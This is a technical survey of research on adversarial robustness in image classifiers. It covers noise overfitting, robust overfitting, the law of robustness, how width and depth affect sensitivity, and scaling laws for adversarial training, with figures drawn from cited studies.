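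The linear example from the previous section shows how large the effect can be. With 100 training examples and 10,000 weak inputs, fitting the label noise added only about 0.02σ² to the squared error on random new examples. The weights that store the noise have a squared length of roughly *n*σ²/*T*, where *n* is the number of training examples and *T* is the total variance of the weak inputs. Here *n* = 100 and *T* = 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, so the length is about 10σ. An attacker can therefore change the prediction by about σ by shifting an input 0.1 along those weights, which is about 7% of a typical input's length. The squared error from the attack is about σ², 50 times what fitting the noise adds on average.

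Benign overfitting requires *T* to be small compared with *n*, so the ratio *n*σ²/*T* grows without limit as data accumulate, unless the noise shrinks fast enough to offset this. In the limit, ordinary risk goes to zero while adversarial risk goes to infinity. If the labels contain no noise, the weight vector is never longer than the true one, so the problem disappears.

More parameters do not necessarily make this worse. If the same total variance is split among more weak inputs, the length of the stored noise stays about the same, but if each additional input adds its own variance, *T* rises and the length falls. With 100,000 weak inputs of the original variance, the length would be about 3.2σ, though the model would recover only about 91% of the strong input's true weight.

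Hao and Zhang proved a similar result for very wide two-layer networks that behave almost linearly during training. They present their findings as evidence against the hope that overparameterised models which overfit benignly will also resist attacks. A theorem known as the law of robustness had encouraged that hope. Weight decay shortens the weight vector, but under some further conditions no amount of it keeps adversarial risk bounded without making ordinary risk much worse. This conflict can disappear if a few strong directions carry most of the useful information, because a model can then ignore the weak ones.

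Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, extended the argument to every method that fits noisy numerical data almost exactly. Fitting the noise adds error under attack, and the amount depends on the largest noise value among the training points within the attacker's reach. More data put more points within reach, which can increase this error. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". In one simulation, they increased the training set from 80 to 300 points. Under attack, the error of a method that smooths over noise fell from 0.191 to 0.121, while the error of a method that fits every point rose from 1.233 to 2.246. With a fixed amount of data, extra input dimensions can reduce the effect by spreading the points out.

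### Stopping early and training on attacks

Networks usually learn the general pattern before they memorise the exceptions, so stopping training in between can prevent some of the harm. In Sanyal and colleagues' artificial task, the network had learned a good boundary by iteration 20 but had not yet fitted the flipped labels. An attack at that stage produced far fewer adversarial examples than one at iteration 160, when the network had fitted all the flipped labels.

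The best time to stop training can be earlier for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. Peng and Yang trained a network on data from 300 cars to predict fuel economy from weight and horsepower. Its ordinary error was lowest after 30 epochs (passes through the training data), while its error under attack was lowest after 20. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, ordinary error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, and error under attack more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042.

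Adversarial training also discourages fitting noise, because the network can fit a mislabelled point only by giving the wrong label to the whole neighbourhood around it. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or about 9,000. Ordinary training fitted all the labels, whereas an adversarially trained network got 997 training examples wrong, 994 of which had random labels. The adversarially trained network still fitted most of the noise, roughly 8,000 random labels.

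The outcome also depends on the training method. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, trained a large network on CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels. Standard adversarial training, which uses only attacked images, failed to fit these labels. TRADES, a variant that fits clean images and penalises any change in the network's output under attack, reached nearly 100% training accuracy even on attacked images. The usual regularisers made little difference. The network had enough capacity to memorise the noise robustly, and the standard method failed because its updates were unstable. When the researchers started with clean images and gradually shifted to attacked ones, the standard method fitted the random labels too.

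A network that avoids memorising can get rare pictures wrong, because a rare but correctly labelled picture looks much like a mislabelled one. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks failed to fit unusual training images and also misclassified similar test images that ordinary networks got right. Accuracy on clean test images fell from 95.25% with ordinary training to 81.62% with the strongest adversarial training they reported.

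Fitting the training data exactly can be harmless under adversarial training if the labels are correct. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* that a simplified image model can fit attacked training data almost perfectly and remain robust on new data, provided the useful signal is strong enough and the attacks are not too large. The noise in their setting consists of irrelevant image patches, and every label is correct, so the result does not contradict the findings about wrong labels.

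### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training has its own form of overfitting, even on standard datasets without added label noise. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked robust error, the share of images that a network gets wrong under attack. Partway through training, robust error on test images began to rise while robust error on training images kept falling, which they called robust overfitting. The table gives robust test error in percent for attacks that can change every pixel value by a limited amount, where pixel values range from 0 to 255.

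| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

Early stopping was the most effective single remedy. On CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 43.2% robust error, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a more elaborate method. In a comparison on a smaller network, early stopping based on 1,000 held-out images gave 46.9%. Other regularisers did worse when training ran to the end, even at their best settings. Weight decay gave 55.2%, and cutout, which masks part of each picture, gave 48.8%. Only early stopping combined with a large set of extra images clearly improved on early stopping alone, with an error of 40.2%.

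Later research suggests that adversarial training itself creates label noise. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, point out that an attack can make a picture of a cat more ambiguous, yet the picture is still labelled as certainly a cat. If attacked pictures should count as cats with only 90% probability, training on many of them with labels of 100% is like training with 10% of labels wrong. To test this, they trained a network in the ordinary way on a fixed set of attacked images, and it overfitted noticeably. A network trained on images with random pixel noise, which does not shift the correct label in the same way, did not overfit. This explanation also fits the finding in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) that robust overfitting is more severe when the training attacks are larger.

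More data can remove much of the problem. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) describes networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without 20 million extra images from a generative model. The best network came before epoch 90 of 400 without the extra images but at the end of training with them, so early stopping then brought little benefit. The curse of sample size does not apply in the same way here, since a network trained on so many images may never fit them all exactly.

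Robust overfitting also provides direct evidence that fitting noise and increasing a network's size have different effects. Rice and colleagues trained networks of many widths and found that training for too long made all of them less robust. As width increased, robust test error at the end of training followed a double descent, while the lowest robust test error reached during training kept falling. Hao and Zhang cite this work among studies showing that greater capacity reduces robustness, but its results on width suggest the opposite.

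Very small networks can avoid robust overfitting because they lack the capacity for it. In experiments by Dong, Liu and Shang, robust test error kept falling in a small network, while in a medium-sized one it fell and then rose. In a larger network it also fell and then rose, but it began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. Even so, according to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), larger and carefully designed networks typically reach substantially higher robust accuracy than compact ones under the same adversarial training.

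## What theory says about size, depth and sensitivity to small changes

To resist small malicious changes to its input, a network has to fit its training examples without letting its output change much around them. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting noisy data this smoothly takes far more parameters than merely fitting it. Their "law of robustness" is the main theoretical reason to expect larger networks to be harder to fool. The law limits how robust a network of a given size can be, but training may produce a much less robust network than the limit allows.

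### The law of robustness

The law measures smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a small change in its input. If the constant is 5, moving the input by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.05. If a classifier with this constant gives positive outputs for one class and negative outputs for the other, an attacker who starts from an output of 1 must move the input by at least 1/5 = 0.2 to change the decision. A small constant therefore guarantees some robustness, but a network with a large constant isn't necessarily fragile, because its output may change sharply only where inputs rarely fall.

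Let *n* be the number of training examples, *d* the number of input dimensions and *p* the number of parameters. Inputs have a length of about 1, and labels lie between −1 and 1. The noise level σ² is the average squared error that would remain if a model predicted the true average label for every input. A model fits below the noise level if its average squared error on the training data is at most σ² − ε for some positive ε, which generally means that it has memorised some of the noise. With high probability, every such model *f* satisfies

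Lip(*f*) ≥ *C* × (ε/σ) × √(*nd*/*p*),

where Lip(*f*) is its Lipschitz constant and *C* stands for constants and logarithmic factors. About *n* parameters are usually enough to fit *n* examples, but with that few the Lipschitz constant is at least of order √*d*. Bringing it down to about 1 takes at least *nd* parameters, or *d* times as many.

The law assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the model's output varies smoothly with its parameters, and that the parameters are not extremely large. If the labels had no noise, a smooth function that captured the true pattern could fit the data perfectly. Without the limit on parameter size, a single parameter could encode a huge number of functions in its digits.

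Finally, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property. If the constant in the definition of isoperimetry is 1, a function on 784-dimensional inputs with a Lipschitz constant of 1 differs from its average by 0.2 or more on at most about 3 inputs in 10 million. The law also covers data made up of several clusters that each have this property.

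The idea of the proof is easiest to see with labels that are +1 or −1 at random, again ignoring constants.

1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant *L*, chosen before anyone sees the data. By isoperimetry, it cannot be close to +1 on many inputs and close to −1 on many others. At least one of these values has a probability of at most e^(−*d*/*L*²).
2. About half of the *n* labels have that rare value, so the function fits all the data with a probability of at most about e^(−*nd*/*L*²).
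3. With *p* parameters, each set to limited precision, a model can represent roughly e^*p* distinguishable functions.
4. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about e^(*p* − *nd*/*L*²). This is tiny unless *p* is at least *nd*/*L*², which is the same as saying that *L* is at least √(*nd*/*p*).

Bubeck and Sellke also showed that the law is close to the best possible. Random points in high dimensions lie far apart, so a model can be built from non-overlapping smooth bumps, one at each training point and as high as that point's label. Storing the position and height of every bump takes *n*(*d* + 1) numbers. This model is smooth and fits all the training data, but it would be useless on new images because its output is zero almost everywhere.

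### What the law predicts for real images

For MNIST, *n* is 60,000 and *d* is 784. The table omits constants, logarithms and the factor ε/σ. The last column shows the largest change, as a share of the image's length, that a Lipschitz constant of this size could guarantee is harmless when the output starts at 1.

| Parameters | Smallest possible Lipschitz constant | Largest guaranteed-safe change |
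|---|---|---|
| 60,000 (*n*) | 28 | 3.6% |
| 600,000 (10*n*) | 8.9 | 11% |
| 6,000,000 (100*n*) | 2.8 | 36% |
| 47,040,000 (*nd*) | 1 | 100% |

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with an experiment by Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), who adversarially trained networks of increasing size on MNIST. Accuracy under attack jumped from roughly 10%, no better than guessing, to roughly 90% at about 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at about 3 million.

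These networks are much smaller than 47 million parameters, possibly because images of digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. Published estimates put MNIST's effective dimension slightly above 10. Bubeck and Sellke assumed a value between 15 and 150, which gives a requirement of about 1 to 10 million parameters. That range overlaps with the network sizes in the experiment and is closer to them than the 60,000 given by the old rule of one parameter per example.

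They describe the comparison as highly speculative. The experiment measured accuracy on new images when an attacker could change each pixel by a limited amount, while the law concerns training error and the total length of the change. They also had to treat the few percent of error that good models make on MNIST as if it were label noise. Some overlap is also easy to find when the effective dimension can fall anywhere in a tenfold range.

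ImageNet has 14 million images of about 200,000 numbers each, and Bubeck and Sellke guessed that its effective dimension was about a hundredth of that 200,000. The law then requires 10 to 100 billion parameters, but the networks adversarially trained on ImageNet by 2021 had between 100 million and 1 billion. Perhaps no robust ImageNet model existed simply because nobody had trained a large enough network.

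This estimate depends heavily on its inputs. One of the studies that Bubeck and Sellke cite puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40, which would lower the requirement to about 560 million parameters, within the range people had already tried. Bubeck and Sellke point out that tightly packed data can behave as if it had more dimensions, which would raise the figure again. Using the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, which has only about 1.28 million training images, would divide any of these estimates by about 11.

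### Size permits smoothness but does not deliver it

The law gives a minimum for the Lipschitz constant but no maximum. A small network that fits the noise must be steep somewhere, but a large one can be just as steep or steeper. A wide network can reproduce any function that a narrower network of the same design computes, however jagged, by setting the extra weights to zero. Common training methods don't always find the smooth solutions. Hao and Zhang's linear models have more than enough parameters and still become extremely sensitive to attack.

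The bound also depends on *n*/*p*, the ratio of training data to parameters, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. It allows a larger network to be smoother only if the training set grows more slowly than the parameter count.

The law does not apply to a network that never fits the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke note that early stopping could achieve this. Compressing a large network into a small one does not help much, because if the small network's training error is still below the noise level, its bound loosens by at most a logarithmic factor in the large network's size.

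The law also concerns only the function's steepest point. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit all the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. Such a function would be steep in only a few places, which an attacker starting from a typical input might not be able to reach.

Real data may not satisfy isoperimetry, so *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) proves a version for any data in a bounded space. Its minimum is of order ε√(*n*/*p*), which is lower by a factor of about √*d*. Under this bound, about *n* parameters might be enough for a smooth fit, or 60,000 for MNIST instead of 47 million. The two results don't conflict, because the new bound is weaker only as a result of assuming less about the data. Wu and colleagues consider their version consistent with practice, because models with about a million parameters can robustly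 fit CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. They also stress that many parameters are necessary for a smooth fit but not sufficient.

Wu and colleagues found a second limit that adding parameters cannot remove. In a bounded space, more data means that points lie closer together, so a model that fits their noisy labels must change quickly between neighbours. The Lipschitz constant must therefore be at least of order ε*n*^(1/*d*). With 60,000 examples, *n*^(1/*d*) is about 3 in ten dimensions but only 1.01 in 784, so the limit matters only when the data have few dimensions or the training set is enormous. In such cases, they suggest using less data or adding input dimensions to spread the points out.

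Even a model with a small Lipschitz constant can do much worse under attack on new data than on its training data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, studied this gap, which Bubeck and Sellke had left as an open problem. They showed that if an attacker can move each input by up to ρ, the average squared error under attack on the training data is at most

(√(ordinary training error) + *L*ρ)²,

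while on new data it is at least the noise level σ². Suppose σ² is 0.04, the ordinary training error is 0.01, *L* is 1 and ρ is 0.05. The error under attack is then at most (0.1 + 0.05)² = 0.0225 on the training data and at least 0.04 on new data. A smooth model that has memorised noise therefore looks more robust on its training data than it is.

More and colleagues used this gap to derive new lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. The bound for all smooth functions at once was again of order *n*^(1/*d*). The bound for only those functions with low error under attack also depended on ρ. Neither bound includes the number of parameters, which would enter only with further assumptions such as isoperimetry. Their work connects smoothness to performance on new data, but it doesn't show that larger networks perform better under attack.

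### Why untrained networks are easy to fool at any width

Before training, a network's parameters are random, which makes its sensitivity easier to analyse. The simplest case is a linear function that multiplies each of *d* inputs by a random weight and adds the results. Suppose each input is about 1 in size and each weight is about 1/√*d*, so the input vector has a length of about √*d* and the weight vector has a length of about 1. The *d* products have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving an output of about 1.

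An attacker can instead make the changes add up. Moving the input a distance of 1 directly against the weights lowers the output by 1, about enough to bring it to zero. This distance is 1/√*d* of the input's length, or 3.6% for an MNIST digit and 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 picture. A random change of the same length would shift the output by about 1/√*d*.

In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that random two-layer networks are almost linear near a typical input, over distances much larger than an attack needs. One step along the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest, therefore flips the sign of the output with high probability. This helps explain both why adversarial examples exist and why they are easy to find.

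Their proof did not cover networks whose width grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so extremely wide networks might have been safer. Montanari and Wu (2023) ruled this out in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, proving that the attack works with no upper limit on width, provided that both the width and the number of input dimensions are large. They also extended the result to networks with more layers. Earlier proofs had shown that the network is nearly linear all around the input, but Montanari and Wu needed to show this only along the direction of the attack.

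If the inputs are rescaled to a length of 1, as in the law of robustness, a random network's slope is about √*d*. For MNIST this is 28, the same as the law's minimum for a network with only *n* parameters. The law allows a network with 47 million parameters to have a slope of about 1, but the network still starts at about 28, and only training can bring it down.

Less has been proved about trained networks. Montanari and Wu cite a proof that two-layer networks are also non-robust after training if they classify every training example correctly. The proof holds only for up to about √*d* training examples, where *d* is the input dimension, which would be 28 examples for MNIST.

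### Depth

Each layer of a network can magnify changes from the layer before, so in the worst case the effects multiply. Twenty layers that each stretch a change by a factor of 1.5 could stretch it 3,325-fold. This usually doesn't happen in untrained networks with random weights, because the standard starting weights keep signals at about the same scale from layer to layer.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri proved in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* that random ReLU networks of any fixed depth, across a wide range of widths, have adversarial examples at a relative distance of order 1/√*d*. ReLU units output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. The constants in the proof grow quickly with depth, so the guarantee that an attack will work is weaker for deeper networks.

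At extreme depth, adversarial examples disappear. A wide random ReLU layer brings any two inputs closer together in direction. If the angle between two inputs is θ, the cosine of the angle between the layer's outputs is about

(sin θ)/π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ.

Two inputs at right angles are about 71 degrees apart after one layer, 60 after two and 53 after three. After enough layers, all inputs point in almost the same direction and the network gives nearly the same output for all of them. An attacker then cannot change the decision, but the network is also useless for telling classes apart. The theorem assumes a depth of at least *d*³, or about 480 million layers for MNIST. Bartlett and colleagues do not know how sensitivity changes between fixed depth and this extreme.

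It is unclear from the law of robustness whether depth makes a network less sensitive to small changes. For a network with *D* layers, Bubeck and Sellke derived a minimum Lipschitz constant of order √(*nd*/(*Dp*)). By this formula, spreading the same number of parameters over 16 layers instead of one would lower the minimum by a factor of four. But this advantage almost vanishes if the product of the layers' stretching factors is moderate, which many training methods try to ensure. Bubeck and Sellke know of no example in which the extra factor of *D* is real.

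### Width, depth and starting weights together

Earlier theoretical results conflicted on the effect of size. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) gave a bound on sensitivity that grows with the square root of the width and exponentially with depth, whereas Bubeck's work suggested that width helps. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, tried to reconcile these findings. They measured how much the output changes on average when the input moves a short distance in a random direction. For a network with one output, this is proportional to the average length of the gradient, so it also reflects how well small attacks work on typical inputs. Because it is an average, it can be low even if the output changes very steeply in a few places.

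They first studied "lazy" training, in which the parameters barely move from their random starting values. With a standard choice of starting weights called He initialisation, their upper bound on average sensitivity is, up to a constant,

√(*D*³*m*/*d*) × e^(−*m*/*D*³) + √(*o*/*d*),

where *m* is the width of the hidden layers and *o* the number of outputs. As the width grows, the square root at the front rises and the exponential falls. For a network with ten layers, 784 inputs and ten outputs, the bound peaks at about 15.4 when the width is 500. It falls to 0.65 at a width of 5,000 and 0.12 at 10,000, and then stays almost flat. Width therefore hurts at first, then helps, and finally makes no difference.

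A peak in an upper bound doesn't prove that sensitivity itself peaks, so Zhu and colleagues also trained fully connected networks on MNIST, with 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384. At all five depths they tested, average sensitivity rose with width and then fell.

Deeper networks were more sensitive when their starting weights were set by He initialisation, but less sensitive with LeCun initialisation, which gives the weights half the variance. The bound for LeCun initialisation shrinks by an extra factor of about 0.71 per layer, or 16-fold between two layers and ten.

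Much of this apparent benefit may only reflect the scale of the weights. Smaller weights shrink a ReLU network's output along with its gradient, and Bartlett and colleagues point out that rescaling the weights does not affect the relative change in the input needed to flip the output's sign. So before training, a network with LeCun initialisation is exactly as easy to fool as the same network with its weights scaled up to He initialisation. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that deep networks with LeCun initialisation are hard to train because the signal fades from layer to layer.

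Lazy training is a poor description of networks that learn new features, because their parameters change a lot during training. Zhu and colleagues studied two-layer networks of this kind that start from very small weights. They proved that the bound on sensitivity falls steadily as width increases early in training. Their MNIST experiments were consistent with this, and the networks were also much less sensitive than lazy ones. The proof does not cover deeper networks or the later stages of training.

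### The number of inputs

A network's input can grow without any change in its parameter count, for instance when a convolutional network receives a higher-resolution picture. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, showed that this alone can make a network more vulnerable. Suppose an attacker can change every pixel by a small amount *a*. Standard starting weights make the output's sensitivity to each pixel about 1/√*d*, and the attacker can choose the sign of every change so that all *d* effects add up. The total effect is

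*d* × *a* × 1/√*d* = *a*√*d*.

At the start of training, this growth barely depends on the network's design, including its depth and width. Enlarging an image from 32 by 32 pixels to 256 by 256 multiplies *d* by 64 and the effect of the attack by eight.

To test whether this holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to widths of 64, 128 and 256 pixels by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds no information, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each resolution. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed the same, but gradients grew roughly in proportion to √*d* and the networks became more vulnerable. Anyone who compared a small network on small pictures with a large network on large ones could easily mistake this effect for an effect of network size. The result is also in tension with the suggestion by Wu and colleagues to add input dimensions,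 since extra dimensions that spread the data out can also give an attacker more inputs to change.

Adversarial training weakened the effect. At high strength it removed the effect, but by then ordinary accuracy had begun to fall. On the enlarged pictures, adversarial training worked about as well as shrinking them back to their original size. On real high-resolution photographs in 12 classes, adversarial training at full resolution balanced accuracy and robustness better than training on shrunken versions, which lose useful detail.

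Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, and that this difference grew during training and with the number of inputs. They suggest that, away from the training points, networks may tend to return to the steepness they had before training. If so, the theorems about random networks would partly apply to trained ones.

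## What experiments on image classifiers show about size

Theory does not settle whether training makes larger networks smoother. Researchers can test this by training networks of several sizes and attacking each one, but a weak attack can make a network seem harder to manipulate than it is.

### How a weak attack can mislead

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a network with adversarial logit pairing, a published defence that teaches a network to give similar outputs for a picture and its attacked version. They attacked the network on ImageNet with PGD, which alters a picture step by step, and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16 out of 255. The network classified 38.1% of the attacked pictures correctly after 10 PGD steps and 2.1% after 2,000.

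A short attack can also hide a large difference between two networks. A version of the defence trained against 10-step attacks scored 47.3% under a 10-step attack and 3.3% under a 2,000-step attack. When Xie and Yuille trained it against 30-step attacks instead, it scored 48.8% and 23.0% under the same two attacks.

Researchers now usually test image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and a third searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The fourth tries random changes without using gradients, so uninformative gradients cannot stop it. A picture counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses AutoAttack for its standard scores. It also accepts attacks tailored to a particular defence, because developers could otherwise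 adapt their networks to the fixed test.

### Networks that differ only in width

Chen and colleagues suspected that failed attacks explained why earlier studies disagreed about size. Several studies that found large networks harder to manipulate, including the MNIST experiments by Madry and colleagues, had relied on the PGD attack without checking that it worked. By contrast, a 1993 analysis had found that networks with fewer units were less sensitive to small changes in their input.

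Chen and colleagues used one convolutional and one fully connected design for MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they used a residual network (ResNet), in which shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers. They built ten versions of each design, from underparameterised to heavily overparameterised, by changing only the width. They trained every network in the ordinary way, without pictures altered to fool it.

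In every version, the error rate rose as the attacker was allowed to make larger changes, but it stayed well below that of the narrow networks in the widest ones. This was true of all three designs, under both PGD and AutoAttack. Better accuracy on unaltered pictures does not fully explain the advantage, because extra width continued to reduce error under attack even where it no longer improved that accuracy.

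They also ran an automated check for six known ways gradient attacks fail, and it raised no warnings. These results do not support their suspicion about the earlier studies, because PGD had worked on the large networks and a more reliable set of attacks gave the same result. Differences in the networks and in what the researchers measured may better explain why the earlier studies disagreed.

Chen and colleagues trained on only 3,000 MNIST digits or 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and tested on 1,000, so each error rate is uncertain by up to about 3 percentage points. The strongest attack on CIFAR-10 was also mild. Spread evenly over the picture, it would change each pixel value by about 1.4 out of 255, whereas the usual limit is 8. The training set stayed the same size as the networks grew, and the law of robustness allows larger networks to be smoother under that condition. The experiments also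 don't show how depth affects robustness.

### A trend across 36 finished models

Another approach is to compare models that other people have already trained. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models with about 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. They measured how often a disturbance made a model misclassify a picture that it had previously got right, and fitted the line

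attack success (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(number of parameters).

The rate therefore falls by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and by about 4 with each doubling. The line gives 42% for ResNet50 (25.6 million parameters), where the actual rate was close to 50%, and 20% for DINOv2-G (1.14 billion), where the actual rate was 10.3%. The line reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters, so the trend cannot continue unchanged far beyond the models tested.

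These disturbances included random shifts in colour and brightness, two kinds of semi-transparent geometric mask, pasted-in objects, corruptions such as blur, and artistic renderings of familiar objects. Unlike PGD, none of them involved searching for the change that would do the most damage to a particular model. Changes made without such a search typically do far less harm, so good results here are weak evidence that a model would resist a determined attacker. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

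The larger models also tended to have more training data, with training sets ranging from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in parameters still lowered attack success by 12.5 percentage points, while a tenfold increase in data lowered it by only 0.5. They did not adjust for data quality, model design or training method, which can matter as much as size. SwinV2-L, with 198 million parameters, had an attack success rate of 16.8%, compared with about 30% predicted by the line. That difference is as large as the predicted effect of a tenfold increase in size.

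The four DINOv2 models are a better comparison because they all learned from the same 142 million pictures. Their robustness improved with size, from 23 million to 1.14 billion parameters. Training can also improve robustness without any change in size. After extra training on masked pictures, ResNet50 came close to human accuracy on such pictures, but the improvement did not extend to masks in new colours.

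### Effective dimensionality

A network's parameter count includes many parameters that barely affect its predictions. Effective dimensionality is an estimate of how many independent combinations of parameters the data have actually determined. It is calculated as

*N*_eff = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + *z*),

where each λᵢ measures how sharply the loss curves when the parameters move in one particular direction, and *z* is a positive constant. A direction with λᵢ much larger than *z* adds almost 1 to the total, and a nearly flat direction adds almost nothing. If *z* is 1 and three directions have curvatures of 100, 10 and 0.1, they contribute 0.99, 0.91 and 0.09, so the effective dimensionality is about 2.

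In *Complexity Matters*, Khachaturov and Mullins (2024) compared effective dimensionality with parameter count in several families of image classifier on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They divided each model's accuracy under attack by its ordinary accuracy, so that higher ordinary accuracy alone would not make a model look more robust. Larger models were usually more robust than smaller ones in the same family, though sometimes only slightly. Size and robustness had little correlation across families. Models with lower effective dimensionality were generally more robust under PGD, AutoAttack and random noise.

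In most families, effective dimensionality fell as the parameter count rose. A larger network may therefore settle on a simpler function, which could explain how it becomes harder to fool despite having more parameters. But effective dimensionality did not fall with size in two families, ResNet on ImageNet and VGG on CIFAR, which were also the main exceptions to the link between effective dimensionality and robustness under AutoAttack.

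Adversarial training provides stronger evidence that effective dimensionality is linked to robustness. Combined with a method that also perturbs the network's weights, it lowered effective dimensionality by 19% to 24% on average, and by about 30% with extra data. After Khachaturov and Mullins removed outliers, a fall of 10 in effective dimensionality was associated with a rise of about 5.5 percentage points in relative accuracy under attack. They caution that these are correlations and that they did not test very large models. Adversarial training could lower effective dimensionality and raise robustness without one causing the other.

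### Depth and width in adversarial training

Adversarial training is harder than ordinary training because the network must correctly classify many altered versions of each picture, so extra capacity should help more. Xie and Yuille tested this by adding layers to adversarially trained ResNets on ImageNet. Going from 152 layers to 338 raised accuracy under attack by 2.4 percentage points, whereas the same change in ordinary training raised accuracy on unaltered pictures by only 0.5. Robustness was still improving at 638 layers, while the benefit for ordinary training had almost disappeared beyond 200.

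Extra layers also add parameters, so this experiment does not separate the effect of depth from that of total size. The gain was also small compared with the effect of the training method. When Xie and Yuille trained the 152-layer network on attacked pictures alone, instead of a mix of attacked and unaltered ones, its accuracy under attack rose from 20.9% to 39.2%.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) showed on CIFAR-10 that width has a less straightforward effect, in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* A network withstands an attack on a picture only if it classifies the picture correctly and no allowed change alters its answer. They used the term "perturbation stability" for the share of pictures that meet the second condition, whether or not the answer is right. They trained the networks with TRADES, in which a setting called λ controls how much weight stability gets.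 The table gives results for 34-layer networks under a 20-step PGD attack, with accuracy and stability in percent.

| Relative width | Ordinary accuracy, λ = 6 | Stability, λ = 6 | Robust accuracy, λ = 6 | Best λ | Robust accuracy, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 | 9 | 48.01 |
| 5 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 | 12 | 55.61 |
| 10 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 | 18 | 56.43 |

At λ = 6, wider networks are more accurate but less stable, and the widest is no more robust than the middle one. But when λ is tuned separately for each width, the widest network is the most robust. Researchers had often chosen λ on a small network and reused it on a large one to save computation, which made large networks look worse than they could be.

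Wu and colleagues attribute the loss of stability to outputs that change more steeply around the training pictures. They measured larger gradients in wider networks during training and derived an upper bound on steepness that grows with the square root of the width. The bound assumes lazy training, so it may not describe these networks well.

Even with the best settings, size brings diminishing returns. Making a network ten times wider, which gives it roughly 100 times as many weights, raised robust accuracy by 8.4 points. The first fivefold increase in width accounted for 7.6 of those points.

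### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Between 2018 and 2023, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8 rose from 44% to 71%. Many of the best networks were very large, so two groups asked how much accuracy could rise with more computation.

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues adversarially trained 320 networks with 36 million to 266 million parameters. They varied the training method, the strength and length of training, and whether the training data included a million synthetic pictures. The best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of computation grew roughly as computation to the power 0.01. Ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by about 1.023, which would raise a score of 60% to 61.4%. Network size mattered more when training included the synthetic pictures.

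Training details could matter more than a tenfold increase in computation. Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt one leading method from its description and released code, but their network reached 59.92% instead of the published 63.58%, and they could not find the cause of the gap.

Their law also predicted poorly what other training recipes could achieve. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 73.71% with hundreds of millions of synthetic pictures. By a rough estimate, their best run used 30 times as much computation as the largest run in the 2023 study. The earlier law would have predicted about 62%.

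Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They fitted the formula

loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. *B* and *E* also depend on the quality of the pictures. Adding parameters shrinks only the first term. A small network with plenty of data gains a lot from growing, but a large network with too little data gains hardly anything. With good pictures, the best use of 100 times as much computation is about 9 times as many parameters and 11 times as many pictures.

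By this reckoning, the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69%, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more data, and it scored 71.59%.

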